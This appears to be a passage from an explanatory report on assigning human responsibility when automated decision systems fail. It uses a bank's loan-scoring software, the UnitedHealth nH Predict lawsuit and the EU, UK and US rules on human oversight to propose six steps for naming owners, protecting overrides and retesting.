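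SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) objects that naming an owner may only move the blame to an employee who didn't design the agent, can't fully inspect it and had little power to stop it. It cites interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that an AI system had in effect made. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the bank's two managers are in this position, and they would still be in it if the bank named them as owners.

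Wiles is right that an organisation needs to know who answers for an agent, and the objection matters only if that person lacks authority. *Who should own AI?* (Smith, 2026) draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders and concludes that naming an owner matters less than giving managers the right decision-making powers and making accountability part of how the organisation judges performance. The survey shows what leaders believe or report, so it can't establish that such arrangements work better. A simple test is whether the named owner could have done anything other than resign on the day before the failure. If not, the bank has named the wrong person.

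### Who should answer, according to managers and experts

Surveys in 2026 found little agreement on who is responsible when AI fails. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that different studies pointed to the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) cites IBM research that found UK businesses split on the same question.

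In October, researchers at Wharton and the research firm GBK Collective published a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers found it unclear who should answer for failures as companies gave AI more autonomy. This uncertainty will matter more if companies extend that autonomy. In the survey, 67% used agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026).

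Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) also compared leaders with entry- and mid-level employees for the first time. Among leaders, 78% thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of those employees agreed. A company that names junior staff as overseers may therefore think it has trained them adequately when many of them disagree.

Experts were more united on a different question. In September, 72% of the AI experts on a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail", according to SmarterArticles. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, said the idea of an autonomous decision maker enabled "blame laundering with better vocabulary". The panel's answer rules out blaming the agent but doesn't settle which person to blame instead.

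*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit claiming that a tool called nH Predict led the US health insurer UnitedHealth to deny care that doctors had approved. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew 90% of the tool's denials were wrong and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

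Both sides' claims need more evidence. If the 90% figure comes from successful appeals, it is weak evidence about the other denials, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. And if human reviewers made every decision, their records should show how often they departed from the tool's predictions and why. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If that is accurate, reviewers had formal authority, but managers had decided how much of it they could use. An inquiry would then do better to start with the people who set the target than with the reviewers.

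### Assigning responsibility in six steps

An organisation can avoid that kind of dispute by deciding who is responsible before anything fails. The order of the steps matters, because the later ones work only if somebody has the power to act on what they reveal.

| Step | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name who chose the system and who may stop it | Slower purchases and changes | The named person lacks the budget or authority |
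| 2. Record reasons for following as well as overruling in high-stakes cases | Staff time | Managers paste in stock phrases |
| 3. Have people who haven't seen the output decide a sample | A full review of each file | Reviewers can guess the output |
| 4. Judge decisions by what the manager knew at the time | Keeping dated copies of files | Ignorance becomes an excuse |
| 5. Protect good-faith overrides | Some extra bad overrides | Bosses punish them informally |
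| 6. Retest after any change of use | Delay | Nobody notices that the use has changed |

At the bank, the head of risk might have chosen the score and its cutoff, while the chief operating officer can suspend the software. The bank should record both names, what each person may change without asking anyone, and what evidence would oblige them to act. Knight Capital's staff tried to repair a faulty router while it was still trading, partly because nobody had told them when to disconnect it. The bank can check that the authority works in practice by having the named person suspend the software for a morning. It should update the record whenever somebody changes jobs, or it will eventually list someone who has left.

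The bank currently asks managers for a justification only when they overrule the score, which makes following it easier. In the earlier example, that paperwork alone raised a manager's threshold for overruling from 50% to 75%. If justifying a decision to follow the score takes the same effort, the threshold returns to 50%. A five-minute note on each of the 1,200 largest of the bank's 12,000 applications would take 100 hours a year.

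A rule could discourage stock phrases by requiring the manager to state in the note the strongest fact in the file against the decision. For the haulage company, a manager who followed the refusal would have to mention the March contract. The manager could still refuse, but the bank couldn't later claim that nobody knew about the contract.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they were made accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A review by Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), suggests that people think most self-critically when they know beforehand that they'll have to explain themselves to someone well informed who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the boss wants to hear,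 they tend to say it. The head of risk should therefore avoid announcing that overrides are unwelcome, or that the bank wants more of them.

The bank could pick 2% of applications at random and have managers decide them without seeing the score. This blind sample would be 240 files a year, at an hour each. At £40 an hour, based on £60,000 for 1,500 hours of reviewing, it would cost about £9,600. The notes and the blind sample together would take less than 3% of the 12,000 hours that eight managers used to spend on applications.

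Blind reviewers will disagree with the software more often than managers who see the score, as they should, because a sensible manager gives the score some weight. The useful figure is how often they are right when they disagree. In the example of 1,000 applications, the manager was right and the software wrong in 80, so the bank might expect about 19 such cases among 240. If managers who saw the score correctly overruled it in only two or three of every 240 files, they would be missing most of the corrections they could make. To learn who was right, the bank would need to follow the outcomes, including those of some companies that the software recommended refusing.

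Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking simulations support keeping some judgements independent. Blind reviews also give managers practice at assessing a company unaided. But the two remaining managers would split 240 files a year, and 120 each is too few to compare their skill reliably. The bank can use the sample to test its arrangement but shouldn't use it to decide bonuses.

Good overrides sometimes fail, and in hindsight they can look like mistakes. Suppose a manager approves 50 loans against the score, correctly judging each company to be 92% likely to repay, just above the bank's 90% threshold. On average, 46 loans will be repaid, earning £6,000 each, and four will default, costing £54,000 each, so the bank gains £60,000. If the head of risk opens a file only after a default, they will see the four defaults and none of the 46 repaid loans.

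Reviewers find it hard to ignore how things turned out. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), people rated the same medical decision as worse if it had ended badly, although the doctor had known the same facts in each version. The simplest remedy is to hide the result from the reviewer. This requires a copy of the file as it stood when the manager decided, including the score and the version of the software that produced it. The reviewer should also ask what the manager could have found out easily. A manager who didn't know about a contract because they skipped a two-minute phone call has a weaker excuse than one who had no way of knowing.

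The bank could promise not to discipline managers for a failed override if they had the authority to make it, recorded their reason beforehand and had no personal interest in the loan. Aviation offers a partial precedent. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots use the system heavily, so protection seems to make people more open, but this doesn't show whether it would improve credit managers' overrides.

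More overruling could make decisions worse on average, as the studies of bail judges and hiring managers suggest. The bank should therefore protect managers from punishment without promising that they can keep overruling the score. If a manager's reasons repeatedly fail to predict repayment, the bank can restrict overrides based on those reasons. To detect informal punishment, it can compare the pay rises of managers who lost money by overruling the score with those of managers who lost as much by following it.

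The bank should list in advance which changes of use require a retest: new kinds of customer, a new purpose, a different cutoff, an update from the supplier, or fewer people reviewing the output. Without a list, each change will look too small to justify one. A hospital study shows why an old test isn't enough. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at a Michigan hospital. The tool's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, although its developer had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The hospital's doctors might reasonably have followed the tool because of the developer's figures.

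Nobody appears to have tested all six steps together. The evidence is strongest for independent judgement, accountability for accuracy and the danger of hindsight, and weakest for protecting overrides. A bank that could take only two steps might start with the names and the blind sample, which together reveal a problem and identify someone who can fix it.

### Whether the law changes anything for the manager

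Laws on automated decisions mostly place duties on organisations. They help with one-sided blame only if the organisation passes those duties on in a way that makes managers as wary of wrongly following the system as of wrongly overruling it. The details of these laws have been changing, so firms should check the current text.

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and for assessing individuals' credit. The duties were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

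The requirement that overseers have authority and support is aimed at the moral crumple zone, though the Act doesn't use the term. A company that appoints an overseer with no power to intervene would break the law and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act deals better with overseers' trust in a system than with their fear of overruling it. It requires that they be able to stay alert to automation bias, but it doesn't protect an employee whose boss resents an override, so an overseer with every power the Act lists may still find it safer to agree with the system. The credit provisions wouldn't help the haulage company either, because they cover people, not companies.

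Data protection law instead limits decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with a right to have a person step in. Douer and Meyer cite Article 22 as a rule that may achieve little, because a firm can comply by adding a person who will then base the decision mostly on the system's information.

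In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid the law on automated decisions by having an employee formally sign off on them. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Lenders had refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases, so a bank employee's formal role at the end was not enough to rule this out. Under this reasoning, a very low override rate is evidence that the law applies. Firms therefore have a reason to care whether their reviewers really decide, though they might respond by asking for a quota of overrides, which would satisfy their lawyers without improving decisions.

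The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions more widely, with safeguards such as the right to contest them. A self-employed lorry driver could use these rights against the bank, but the haulage company couldn't. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Douer and Meyer's measure could help show whether involvement was meaningful, as long as nobody treats a high score as proof of good judgement.

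US bank regulators came closest to addressing incentives. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, calling for "effective challenge" of models by informed people who could get them changed. The regulators recognised that such people need suitable incentives, and mentioned pay and company culture. They also told banks to analyse overrides, because frequent overrides, or overrides that improved a model's results, were a sign that the model might need rebuilding.

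It is much better to treat an override as information about the model than as a manager's offence. But the guidance focused mainly on overrides that were frequent or successful, so its override checks would not have flagged a bank whose managers never dared to overrule a model. It was also guidance rather than law, and it dealt more with whole models than with single decisions. In October 2025 the OCC told smaller banks that they could adapt their checks to their own risks and didn't have to validate every model annually. That saves money on simple models, but a change in how a model is used could also go untested for longer.

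UK banking already has a more personal approach. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators can penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps in their area of responsibility. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved to a new computer platform in 2018, many customers couldn't use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank properly supervised its main supplier.

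That case involved a computer migration rather than a score, but the same reasoning could apply to an executive who buys loan software and takes the supplier's word that it is accurate. The person fined had authority over the supplier and was punished for failing to check, not for overruling anyone. A credit manager is too junior for such a penalty, so the consequences of following a bad score still depend on whether the head of risk ever reviews the files in which nobody disagreed with the score.
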